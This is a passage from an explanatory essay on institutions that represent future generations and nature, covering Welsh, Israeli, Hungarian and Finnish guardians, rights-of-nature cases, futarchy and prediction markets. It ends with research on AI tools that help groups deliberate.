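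Price (2026), in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, lists other changes, relying largely on the commissioner's own account. They include a new school curriculum, a shift towards greener transport and a government promise to deal with pollution in all Welsh rivers instead of only protected ones. In the clearest example, though a small one, the seaweed farm Câr-y-Môr used the Act to appeal successfully against a short-term licence, which made long-term investment easier.

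Independent assessments are less favourable. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and some working practices, but that some bodies had given it little or no explicit thought. Audit Wales said the Act was not "driving the system-wide change that was intended". Even a largely favourable review by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales attributed the Act's success more to leadership and commitment than to established procedures, which suggests that progress could fade when enthusiastic leaders leave.

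Witnesses told the Senedd committee about "future-generations washing", in which organisations adopt the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before. Few of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part in the committee's discussions knew much about the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but many felt that officials ignored their views. Public Health Wales asked whether the Act had made organisations attend to long-term outcomes or just given them more reports to write. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, said that bodies set and measure their objectives in such different ways that nobody can assess their overall progress.

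### Healthy life expectancy

Healthy life expectancy, one of the Act's own indicators, is falling in Wales. Nation.Cymru's *Your postcode could cost you 19 years of healthy life* (2026) describes official figures from October in which it fell for the fourth reporting period in a row, to 58.5 years for women and 59.2 for men. The gap between the most and least deprived areas was about 19 years for women and 18.1 for men, the widest yet recorded for men.

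This decline is poor evidence against the Act because it began before the Act existed and is also happening in places that have no such law. Perks (2025), in *The goal for a healthier Wales*, measures it from 2011 to 2013. According to Office for National Statistics figures in Nation.Cymru, healthy life expectancy across the United Kingdom fell from 63.7 years in 2012–14 to 60.9 in 2022–24 for women, and from 62.9 to 60.7 for men.

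The Welsh Conservatives' *Healthy Life Expectancy Declines In Wales, With Women Worst Affected* (2026) reports that healthy life expectancy for Welsh women fell by 3.7 years over a decade, the steepest fall in the UK, and blames Labour, which then governed Wales. The UK-wide fall for women was 2.8 years, or 0.9 years less. But the pandemic and cuts in public spending may have done more harm in Wales, which is poorer and older than the UK as a whole. The Act could still have helped. If it had added half a year of good health, Welsh women would have lost 4.2 years without it, and the published fall would still be 3.7 years.

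The indicator also responds very slowly to the kind of action the Act is meant to encourage. Statisticians calculate it from the current death rates and reported health of people of every age. Many of the people in poor health are in their sixties and seventies, and their health reflects decades of work, smoking and housing before 2015. Children born since the Act took effect are ten or younger, and few people that young are seriously ill. Even a very effective programme for infants would barely affect the figure before the 2060s.

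The same caution applies to good trends. The October figures also showed much cleaner air than in the 1970s, but most of that period came before the Act, and the decline of coal and stricter rules on car exhausts would have cleaned the air even without it.

Spending on prevention is a fairer test, because the Act calls for it directly and officials control it. The record is discouraging. BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* (2025) reports that funding for preventive health measures had been cut while hospitals struggled to meet demand, which the commissioner called "an act of collective self-sabotage". His work suggests that health boards spend less than 5 per cent of their money on prevention, though Wales has had no reliable way to track such spending. He planned to release a tool to do this in late October 2026. The government that took office this year has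 appointed a deputy minister for prevention, who has asked colleagues to protect the money in the next budget. If the money still goes to prevention when hospitals are under pressure in a bad winter, that would be better evidence for the Act than any change in life expectancy so far.

### Israel, Hungary and Finland

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and chose a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. He could demand information from ministries and give an opinion on bills that affected later generations, in fields such as health, education and the environment. Committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare, so he could in effect delay a bill. That gave him influence over politicians who wanted to pass bills quickly. Some of them resented this, and they also complained about the commission's cost. When his term ended in 2006, the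 Knesset appointed no successor, and it later repealed the law.

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as the country's first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints, join court cases and seek to suspend official decisions that threatened serious environmental harm. In 2010 the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution, and from 2012 it merged the separate ombudsmen into a single office. The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy in that office and now depends on its head for the strongest measures.

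The new constitution also included a duty to preserve natural resources for future generations, and this has had some effect. In 2018 the Constitutional Court blocked a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The country's president brought the case, so the protection did not depend on the weakened ombudsman.

Finland took a gentler approach with its Committee for the Future, a group of 17 members of parliament that began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Once each parliamentary term, the government reports on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee writes the parliament's reply. The committee also studies new technology. It seldom handles bills and can't delay them.

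| Guardian | Power to delay | Power to advise | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission, 2001–06 | In effect, by asking for time to give an opinion | On bills in many fields | One term; no successor, then repeal |
| Hungary's separate ombudsman, 2008–11 | In some cases, through officials and courts | On laws and complaints | Merged into a larger office with fewer powers |
| Finland's committee, since 1993 | None | Through its replies and studies | Has outlasted many changes of government |
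| Wales's commissioner, since 2016 | None | Public bodies must answer recommendations publicly | Survived a change of governing party in 2026, but not yet a hostile government |

Two abolished offices are weak evidence that a guardian cannot have both power and a long life. Fidesz weakened many Hungarian watchdogs that had nothing to do with the future. Finland's committee may have lasted partly because its members belong to the parliament they advise and all the larger parties have seats on it. An outsider with the same modest powers might have been easier to remove.

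A power to delay would be worth having if it could last. In the valley, delaying the drainage scheme by two years would cost 4 million in income, while cancelling it would save 140 million over 200 years, counting every year's money equally. If a guardian delayed many schemes of this size, most of them harmless, the delays would pay for themselves if one in every 36 schemes was as bad as the drainage scheme and was cancelled because of the delay.

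### An envoy for the United Nations

The idea of a global guardian is at least as old as the Brundtland Commission, which reported on sustainable development in 1987. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced in 2021 that he planned to appoint an envoy for future generations. In September 2024, member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they only took note of his proposal. A senior UN official said at a conference in Hamburg on 7 October that the appointment would come within weeks, and the United Nations University told readers to expect it soon.

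The UN had still not appointed an envoy a year later, when more than 70 organisations signed an open letter asking it to do so, according to SOIF's *Why an UN Envoy for Future Generations cannot wait*. SOIF, a non-profit group that promotes long-term planning, said donors were willing to pay for the post. According to the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, a page that tracks this part of the declaration, officials had completed the envoy's terms of reference and budget proposals, but the appointment was "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and continuing reforms, until member states decided otherwise. The UN has therefore proposed an envoy, but there is no public sign that anyone has ever held the post. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may not share his interest in it.

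### Stronger reforms

The philosopher Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed going much further in a 2021 essay, *Longtermist Institutional Reform*. They recommended four changes:

- Research bodies and archivists inside government would study long-run trends and keep the records that later people need to judge present decisions.
- Lawmakers would have to publish a *posterity impact assessment*, a statement of how a proposal is likely to affect future generations.
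- A permanent *futures assembly* of citizens chosen by lot would advise on behalf of people not yet born.
- A chamber of the legislature would serve future generations alone.

The Welsh record suggests that impact assessments would help least if they were introduced without the other changes. Wales already requires public bodies to think about the long term and report on it, and critics say many treat this as a form to fill in. Archivists might improve the assessments. If someone checked in 2046 whether the forecasts of 2026 had come true, officials would have a reason to forecast honestly, and a later government would know which methods to trust.

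A chamber for future generations could vote, which no existing guardian can do. Members chosen by lot would not face election, but they would also have little personal reason to do the job well, since their successors could not reward or punish them. One possible remedy is to withhold part of their pay for 30 years and let the chamber's members at that time decide how much of it they should receive. The next group would then judge those members in the same way. The incentive would weaken if each group expected the next to be lenient, and some members would die before being paid.

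Existing legislators would have to agree to create such a chamber and give up some power to it. Knesset members would not tolerate even an official who could only ask for more time. A futures assembly looks easier to establish because it would only give advice at first. It could gain powers later if the public came to trust it.

### A river and a forest

Guardians for nature face an additional problem because animals, unlike future people, will never vote. People can believe a river needs a representative without believing it has moral standing, since a representative may also be a practical way to protect those who depend on the river.

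In 2017, New Zealand's parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua Act, which made the Whanganui River a legal person. The Act was part of a settlement with Māori who had fought over the river through petitions and court cases since the nineteenth century. It treats the river as a living whole from the mountains to the sea. Two people share the office of Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's human face. The Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one, the government nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both for three-year terms. Both must act on behalf of the river rather than whoever nominated them.

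The river's guardians judge its interests by four values in the Act, which come from the local people's understanding of the river. Officials must take these values and the river's legal status into account when they make certain decisions about it. But Te Pou Tupua has no general veto, and the Act left private property and existing permits unchanged, including permits for a hydroelectric scheme that diverts water from the river's upper reaches. The arrangement gives the river a representative that later governments can't easily ignore. It also draws authority from people who have lived beside the river for centuries, a history that a new guardian elsewhere couldn't copy.

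Ecuador's 2008 constitution instead gives rights to nature and lets any person go to court to enforce them, so nobody has to appoint a guardian first. The local government of Cotacachi brought a case over Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest where a state mining company had permission to explore for minerals. The forest is home to the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey. In 2021 the Constitutional Court applied the rights of nature to the forest.

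The constitution requires the state to restrict activities that could drive species to extinction or destroy ecosystems. The court held that this duty applies even when scientists are uncertain about the harm. It found that officials had approved the exploration without enough evidence that it was safe, and that they had violated the rights of the forest as well as local people's rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation. It cancelled the permits and banned mining in the reserve.

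Los Cedros is the most decisive result any of these guardians has achieved. The judges could apply a constitutional rule against causing extinctions, which the company could not show it would obey, so they didn't have to work out the forest's interests. Such a rule gives much less guidance when every option harms something, as in the dispute over the coypu. The rule could also be lost if the constitution changed. In 2025 Ecuador's president asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution, and they refused.

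### A seat for nature in Wales

The National Infrastructure Commission for Wales advises ministers on matters such as energy and flooding, looking up to 80 years ahead. In 2024 it recommended that the government treat nature as a stakeholder in decisions about floods. It then tried the idea itself by appointing Elspeth Jones as its *Nature Guardian* for six months. She joined the commissioners' meetings and discussions.

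The commission did not expect the trial to change policy. Its main finding, quoted in the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *National Infrastructure Commission for Wales*, was that Jones's presence changed how commissioners asked questions and made trade-offs more visible, in a way that was "subtle and uneven – but real". The commissioners learned that a guardian has to join early, because objections to a nearly finished plan sound like obstruction, and that each organisation needs to define the role for itself. They doubted that one person could speak for all of nature, and concluded that a guardian may do more good by asking questions and bringing in scientists, local people and others than by announcing what nature wants. Jones said in Business News Wales' *Report Urges Welsh Government to give Nature a Voice in Climate Policy* (2026) that the role needs a clear purpose and colleagues willing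 to listen.

These are the impressions of people who chose to run the trial. Clubb (2026), in *Reflections on Chairing the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales*, calls the trial one of the commission's most influential pieces of work, but he chaired the commission. Official notes of the commission's December 2025 meeting mention a workshop on how the trial had "landed" with commissioners, but no recommendation that changed because of the trial. As with citizens' assemblies, a randomised comparison would be a better test.

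When asked about the commission's report, the government referred to an earlier letter in which the deputy first minister, Huw Irranca-Davies, said the government did not intend to make nature a key stakeholder "at this time". According to Johannes (2026), in *Report calls for nature to ‘have a seat at the table’*, Irranca-Davies thought existing laws already gave officials a clear way to value nature. But the commission argues that even where the laws are sound, environmental promises often fail because nobody considers nature when making the big decisions about land and money.

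### The democratic objection

A representative who misjudges what voters want can lose the next election, but a guardian who misjudges what people in 2150 will want can never find out. Critics conclude that guardians will tend to present their own opinions as the wishes of future people. This could easily happen in Wales, where Walker has called for higher pay, a law to support culture and new arrangements for community energy. Each may be good for later generations, but Welsh voters disagree about such policies today, and opponents might wonder why the other side has an official to speak for it.

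Defenders reply that nobody can avoid guessing what future people will want. An authority that drains a wetland is guessing too, usually without saying so. Some guesses are much safer than others. People in 2150 will almost certainly need clean water and fertile soil, but it is less certain that they will care about the Welsh language, which is one of the Act's seven goals. A guardian who protects only what people need for almost any way of life can claim more authority than one with a full political programme.

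The second part of the objection concerns power over later voters. Thomas Jefferson made this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about 19 years, and proposed that every law should expire after that time. Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, so the living owe something in return. He added that if every law had an expiry date, people would stop trusting contracts and property as the date approached.

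Jefferson's rule would not have protected the valley. A law permitting the drainage would expire in year 19, a year before the fishery began to decline, and its expiry would not bring the wetland back. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that people not yet born have no claim to a say in today's laws, because they will be free to repeal them. That is a good reason not to give them votes on tax rates or speed limits, but it doesn't apply to an extinction or a drained marsh, which a later parliament can't undo by repealing a law.

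Guardians differ in how much they restrict later voters. The Senedd can amend or abolish the Welsh Act by passing another, while Ecuadoreans who want to mine Los Cedros may have to change their constitution. The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli suggested something in between. If a bill seemed likely to do serious harm to later generations, a third of the members of a legislature could postpone it until after the next election or call a referendum on it. Voters would keep the final say, and politicians could not rush through an irreversible decision without them. But those voters would still be people alive today, and if they wanted to drain a wetland, Ekeli's rule would only delay the draining by a few years.

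## Can forecasts and betting markets steer policy towards long-run wellbeing?

A guardian who cares about people in 2150 still has to predict how a policy would affect them. Robin Hanson, the economist who objected to the long reflection, thinks legislators are bad at predicting the effects of policies even over much shorter periods, and he would leave the predictions to people who bet on them. In *Futarchy*, he outlines a form of government in which voters choose a measure of national welfare and betting markets determine which policies are adopted to raise it.

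### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) argues that democracies often adopt policies that well-informed people already know are harmful. Markets are better at collecting what people know, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by correcting it. He reports that betting markets came closer than national polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons.

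Suppose the valley authority is considering a dam. It would supply cheap electricity and stop small floods, but it would trap the silt that feeds the wetland and block fish from swimming upstream. Residents elect representatives to define a measure of welfare and make sure somebody measures it honestly. The representatives choose a score from 0 to 1 that combines income, health and fish stocks 50 years from now.

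Traders then bet on that score in two markets. In both, a claim pays the score in dollars, so a score of 0.66 pays 66 cents. Trades in one market count only if the authority builds the dam, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. After two weeks, claims cost 58 cents in the dam market and 63 cents in the no-dam market. Traders expect the valley to do better without the dam, so the authority rejects it, and everyone who bought in the dam market gets their money back. Trades in the no-dam market stand, so if the score turns out to be 0.66, someone who bought at 63 cents makes 3 cents and the seller loses 3.

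Hanson describes an equivalent method that makes the mathematics clearer. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the authority will build the dam, a claim that pays $1 only if it does is worth 40 cents. A claim that pays the welfare score only if the authority builds the dam is worth 0.4 × 0.58, or 23.2 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives 0.58, the expected welfare score with the dam.

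A policy becomes law only if its price is clearly higher. In one version of the rules, the gap must be at least twice the usual difference between buying and selling prices in each of two consecutive weeks. Another market can veto the policy if traders expect it to lower welfare under the definition representatives will use a year later. This gives voters some protection against a badly designed measure of welfare, since traders who spot a flaw can bet that representatives will fix it. Hanson accepts that no measure will be perfect and that traders would approve policies that raised the measured score without improving anyone's life.

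Hanson's simplest measure is an average of the square root of GDP over the indefinite future, discounted at a few per cent a year. At 3 per cent, if GDP held steady, everything after the first century would make up about 5 per cent of the total. Voters could choose a lower rate and include environmental quality, foreigners and animals in the measure. *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, mentions a measure based only on whether the nation survives for a very long time, though traders would have to wait that long for their money.

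### Fifty years is a long wait

Suppose a trader thinks a claim that costs 50 cents is worth 60. If it pays out tomorrow, she expects to gain 20 per cent overnight. If it pays out in 50 years, the same expected gain comes to less than 0.4 per cent a year, while a bond paying 4 per cent a year would multiply her money by seven over that time. She therefore has no financial reason to correct the price, even if she is sure it's wrong.

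Locked-up money also distorts prices by making near-certain claims cost less. In 2025 the betting site Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months a contract that paid $1 if he did not return cost about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that buyers could make about 4.2 per cent, but only by tying up their money for most of the year. The price was therefore compatible with near certainty that he would not return. Gebele and Matthes estimate that delays in payment explain roughly 48 to 88 per cent of the tendency for near-certain claims to cost less when their payout is further away.

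Betting against an unlikely event ties up a lot of money for a small gain, so prices on distant events tend to drift towards 50 cents. In the valley, this might leave the two options in the right order but shrink the gap between them. If both prices moved four-fifths of the way to 50, they would fall from 58 and 63 cents to 51.6 and 52.6. A real difference of 5 cents would then appear as 1 cent, which might be too small to act on under Hanson's rule.

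It isn't clear how large the distortion is. Page and Clemen (2013) studied 1,787 markets and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in those with more than 100 days to run. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated 400 markets with language models as traders and found a much smaller effect. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years raised the average error by only 0.72 points, although traders cut the share of their wealth in the market from 75 to 17 per cent. The earlier estimates may have been inflated because real traders usually know less about distant events, whereas Maresca gave traders equally good information over both periods. But language models may trade more rationally than people, and a two-year simulation may not show how large the distortion would be over fifty years.

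One fix is to pay interest on stakes. In Maresca's simulations, this removed about 83 per cent of the extra error and raised the share of wealth in the market to 62 per cent. Kalshi, another large betting site, began paying interest on open bets in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. The rates are close to those on savings accounts, too low for people who could buy shares instead. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) estimates that over ten years, a trader on one such platform would need an advantage of about 20 per cent to match ordinary investments. Some sites lend traders money against their bets, but *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* notes that the loan is always smaller than the stake, so traders still bear part of the cost of waiting.

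Hanson had already suggested a better version, in which people bet with shares in an index fund or inflation-protected government bonds. The trader's stake would then grow with the stock market while she waited, and she would receive extra shares if she won.

This makes waiting affordable, but it still gives skilled people little reason to study the next century. If our trader stakes a fifth of her wealth on a claim that costs 50 cents and has a 60 per cent chance of paying a dollar, she will end up 20 per cent richer or poorer than if she had not bet, and will find out which in 50 years. If she could instead make an equally good one-year bet every year and won 30 of the 50, she would multiply her wealth by 2.7. The best forecasters will probably choose markets where they can bet every year.

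Another fix is to replace one long market with a chain of short ones. *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes that platforms automatically create a series of markets, each forecasting the next. Hanson's version defines total welfare as this year's result combined with next year's total welfare, as officials will then define it, so traders could collect their money after a year.

But in a chain, traders bet mostly on what later traders will believe. A biologist who knows that the dam will ruin the fishery in year 20 profits from next year's price only if she convinces other traders by then. Hanson expects people to publish what they know once they have placed their bets, which would help if the evidence is persuasive. He admits that long-term swings in overall prices are one of the main possible failures of existing markets, because risk and delay discourage traders from correcting them. A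 chain also has to stay unbroken, and if each year brings a 2 per cent chance that the platform closes or the government abandons the measure, it has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

No change to a market's design would let people collect on a bet that the world will end. Prices therefore reflect only futures in which somebody can still pay, so a policy that made people richer but might kill everyone could look attractive. Hanson suggests including in the welfare measure a later estimate of how close the nation came to destruction. Traders would then be predicting the judgment of the officials who made the estimate.

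### Does the price show what the policy would cause?

Even a well-informed market can mislead policymakers. Suppose the ministry deciding on the dam knows whether a large factory is coming to the valley, but traders don't and put the chance at 50 per cent. If the factory comes, the welfare score will be 0.80 without the dam and 0.75 with it. If the factory doesn't come, the score will be 0.50 without the dam and 0.45 with it. The dam lowers welfare by 0.05 in either case. But the dam is easier to afford if the factory comes, so the ministry has a 90 per cent chance of building it if the factory comes and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't.

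A trader in the dam market should reason that if the authority builds the dam, the factory is probably coming. The expected score is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.72 with the dam and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.53 without it. The prices make a harmful dam appear to raise welfare by 0.19, although no trader has made a mistake.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, considers this fatal to the basic design. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but this is largely because they tend to be richer, thinner and healthier. Taking vitamin D pills lowers the risk much less. Dynomight argues that, in the same way, a price that depends on a decision reflects everything the decision reveals as well as what it causes.

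Hanson has discussed the problem since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that it arises only when the decision uses information that prices do not yet reflect. A government can avoid this by letting the market decide, or by allowing officials to trade on what they know. It should also set the time of the decision in advance. If the market alone decided on the dam, a decision to build would no longer signal the factory, and the prices would have the right gap between them, at 60 cents with the dam and 65 without it.

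Dynomight replies that bias can remain even when the market decides. In one example, two coins each have a market, and whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped and pays a dollar for heads. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader might pay more for a claim on B. She will win if others discover that B always lands heads, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall, it won't be flipped and she will get her money back.

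Bolton Bailey tested this in a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Until then, traders had priced B far above A, as Dynomight predicted. Dynomight accepts that the closing prices were correct, but points out that if the truth might come out at any moment, prices can stay wrong until the end. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices are biased in both cases. He replies that the bias appears only because information can arrive after traders set a price and before the decision, and that governments can avoid this sequence. If they don't know when they will decide, they can hold a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

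He would also have the government reject about 5 per cent of winning proposals at random. Those rejections would be due to chance rather than hidden knowledge, so prices for *not* adopting a policy would be more reliable, though prices for adopting one could still be biased. In a purer experiment, the authority could roll two dice and, only on a double one, toss a coin to decide on the dam. If bets counted only in those cases, their prices would show what the dam causes, but a bet on the dam would go ahead just once in 72 times, so few people would bother to research it.

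Dynomight is right that cancelling bets does not make a correlation causal, and Hanson is probably right that a careful design can remove most of the error. But his strongest remedies require ministers to give up control of the decision or reveal what they know. Governments are more likely to start by using market prices as advice, which leaves the most room for bias.

Ordinary betting prices need even more interpretation. In July, Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) compared movements in the betting odds that the Democratic candidate Platner would drop out with movements in the odds that the Democrats would win. It concluded that he was lowering the party's chances by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. This assumes that the news behind those movements mainly changed the odds of his leaving and did not separately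 damage the party.

### Who has tried it?

No country has adopted futarchy. Hanson helped design the Policy Analysis Market, an American government project to estimate how American policy would affect events in the Middle East. The government cancelled it in July 2003 after critics called it "terrorism futures". Companies have had some success with ordinary forecasting markets. At Hewlett-Packard, the markets beat official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, but managers still made the decisions.

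Most organisations that let markets decide are cryptocurrency projects. *Futarchy today* (2024), a presentation by Butter, a company that builds such markets, describes two approaches. MetaDAO judges proposals by their expected effect on the price of its own token. Others use a separate measure to decide which projects to fund. Butter listed Uniswap and Optimism as partners for early 2025.

Optimism, which runs a network linked to the Ethereum blockchain, held its trial that spring. Forecasters used play money to predict how much each applicant's deposits would grow over about three months if it received a grant, and the applicants with the highest forecasts won. Growth fell far short of the forecasts. Play money may have encouraged careless bets, and picking the highest of many uncertain forecasts tends to select those that are too high. The trial also shows little about long-run wellbeing,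 because depositors can quickly withdraw their money.

MetaDAO's traders can sell whenever they like, so they don't have to lock up money for years. But token prices are easier to influence than national welfare. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways a proposer can make the token trade higher if a proposal passes, even when the proposal doesn't create matching value for token holders. For example, the proposer might promise to buy tokens at a generous price. The post concludes that a robust system needs human reviewers, who would hold some of the power that markets were meant to take from officials. Hanson is less worried about manipulation, because a trader who pushes a price the wrong way offers easy profits to others, and laboratory experiments support him. But this protects only against false prices, and the higher price is correct if the proposer really will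 buy the tokens.

None of these organisations can observe what would have happened under the option it rejected, so a rising token price is weak evidence that the market chose well.

### How far ahead can people see?

A market can only collect knowledge that somebody has. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political forecasts by 284 experts. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reported that those experts' accuracy had declined towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead. It also described a later tournament that identified unusually good amateurs, or superforecasters, who were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. That is a large improvement, but it still covers less than a year.

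Some subjects are easier to forecast. Tetlock and three colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose these subjects because they change slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy fell faster the further ahead people forecast. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades, but success on slow-moving subjects comes partly from knowing that most things will stay as they are.

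Much of what matters in the valley happens even more slowly. If the reservoir would hold 80 million cubic metres and the river carries 1 million cubic metres of silt a year, silt would fill it in about 80 years. An engineer can predict this much more confidently than anyone can predict who will govern the valley in ten years or what electricity will cost in thirty.

Forecasts about the whole century are harder to judge because nobody can score them yet. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped to run, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1 per cent chance, and the median subject expert gave it 6 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the questions resolved by then, and that people's accuracy on those questions had no clear link to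 their estimates of long-run risk. Good short-term forecasters may still be better at forecasting 2100, but so far their records don't show which long-run estimates to trust.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes deeper than poor forecasting. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems clearly better than killing her, but she turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action, like draining the wetland, affects who will be born, and those people's actions affect who is born after them. We can foresee only a tiny part of the total effects. Lenman argues that if an action's total consequences determine whether it is right, we have almost no idea which actions are right.

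One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit's mercy might have led to a tyrant, but killing the woman might equally have made room for one. Suppose the dam's foreseeable effects are worth +1, and its unforeseeable effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. Its expected value is still +1, so building it is the better bet. But the chance that building it will turn out better than not building it is only about 50.04 per cent. Lenman finds such a slight reason unconvincing as a basis for morality, and he doubts that ignorance entitles anyone to treat the good and bad possibilities as equally likely.

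Hilary Greaves defends the reply for some cases in *Cluelessness* (2016). She argues that it is reasonable to set aside an action's hidden effects when there is no reason to think they are more likely to be good than bad. She worries more about actions with systematic effects in both directions. Cheap electricity from the dam might attract people to the valley. They could bring skills and wealth, but also take water and land from its wildlife. There are specific reasons on each side and no obvious way to weigh them. Suppose an official can honestly say only that the dam's long-run expected value lies between −40 and +60. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 today changes the range to −39 to +61, so the official still cannot say whether the expected value is positive or negative.

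Some philosophers say that either choice is then permissible, and others say that the official should rely on the effects she can assess. Christian Tarsney asks how long effects are likely to last. If later events have a 1 per cent chance each year of wiping out an effect, it lasts 100 years on average, and if the chance is 0.1 per cent, it lasts 1,000. A change in electricity prices will probably fade well within a century but the loss of a fish species will not, so the official has more reason to worry about the loss, even if she can't predict everything that follows from it.

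A betting market would not remove this kind of ignorance. Even if traders could defend any price between 40 and 70 cents, the market would still produce a single price, which might look far more precise than their knowledge. Markets suit questions whose answers will be known soon. Notes from a conversation with Hanson, published by Open Philanthropy, suggest that an aid organisation could use markets to choose a water project by its expected effect on mortality. The valley authority could use a market to forecast how many young fish there would be in five years with and without the dam, and leave engineers and biologists to assess the slower effects.

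Under Hanson's rule, the authority keeps things as they are unless one price is clearly higher. That default is sensible for a dam that would be hard to remove, but less so for the town on the flood plain, where people will build more houses behind the same wall if the authority does nothing for fifty years.

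## What can AI add to collective decisions about the long term, and what can it damage?

Betting markets still depend on ordinary politics, because residents have to agree on what welfare means before anyone can bet on it. Researchers have built AI systems to help groups reach such agreements and have tested them on thousands of people. Proposals for what these systems should ultimately serve are supported mostly by argument rather than testing, as is the most serious warning about AI, that institutions may neglect people once machines can do their work.

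### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the *Habermas Machine* in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Google DeepMind built it from large language models, programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

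If five residents used the machine to discuss the valley's wetland, it would work like this:

1. Each resident privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts.
4. The machine combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the residents the drafts that do best.
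5. The residents rank those drafts themselves, and each privately criticises the winner.
6. The machine writes new statements that take account of the criticisms. The residents rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The counting rule matters because many drafts are nearly identical. Suppose four of seven residents want to keep the wetland and three want to drain it. If each resident votes for only one draft, and the four split evenly between two similar drafts, the draft for draining wins with three votes because the other two get two each. The machine uses full rankings and a counting rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote.

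Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by giving one participant in each of 75 groups that role and promising a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Group members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison did not include the criticism stage. In other tests, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time.

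The discussions also brought people closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. On average the score rose by about 8 points. When a group moves from a three-to-two split to four to one, its score rises by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions became no more united.

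In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to reflect the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements from the machine caused such shifts, although their test may have been too small to detect a modest bias.

The assembly heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts. If all five residents wrongly believed that the fishery would survive the drainage, the machine could write a clear and popular statement that was wrong.

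### Later experiments

Groups often go wrong because members discuss what everyone knows and never mention what only they know. For example, an angler may have noticed fewer young fish, while a builder has seen cracks in the flood wall. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help members share such knowledge. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them.

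In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when people agreed too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33 per cent) and in 52 of the 92 groups with one (57 per cent). Whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy. Part of the gain may have come from agreement itself, because only unanimous groups could count as correct, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous.

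In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which AI facilitators changed groups' decisions without significantly increasing agreement. The 879 participants, in groups of three, had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among charities, and their choices determined where $7,200 of real donations went. The facilitators changed the share that went to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. On a council budget of £100 million, a shift of that size would redirect £5.5 million.

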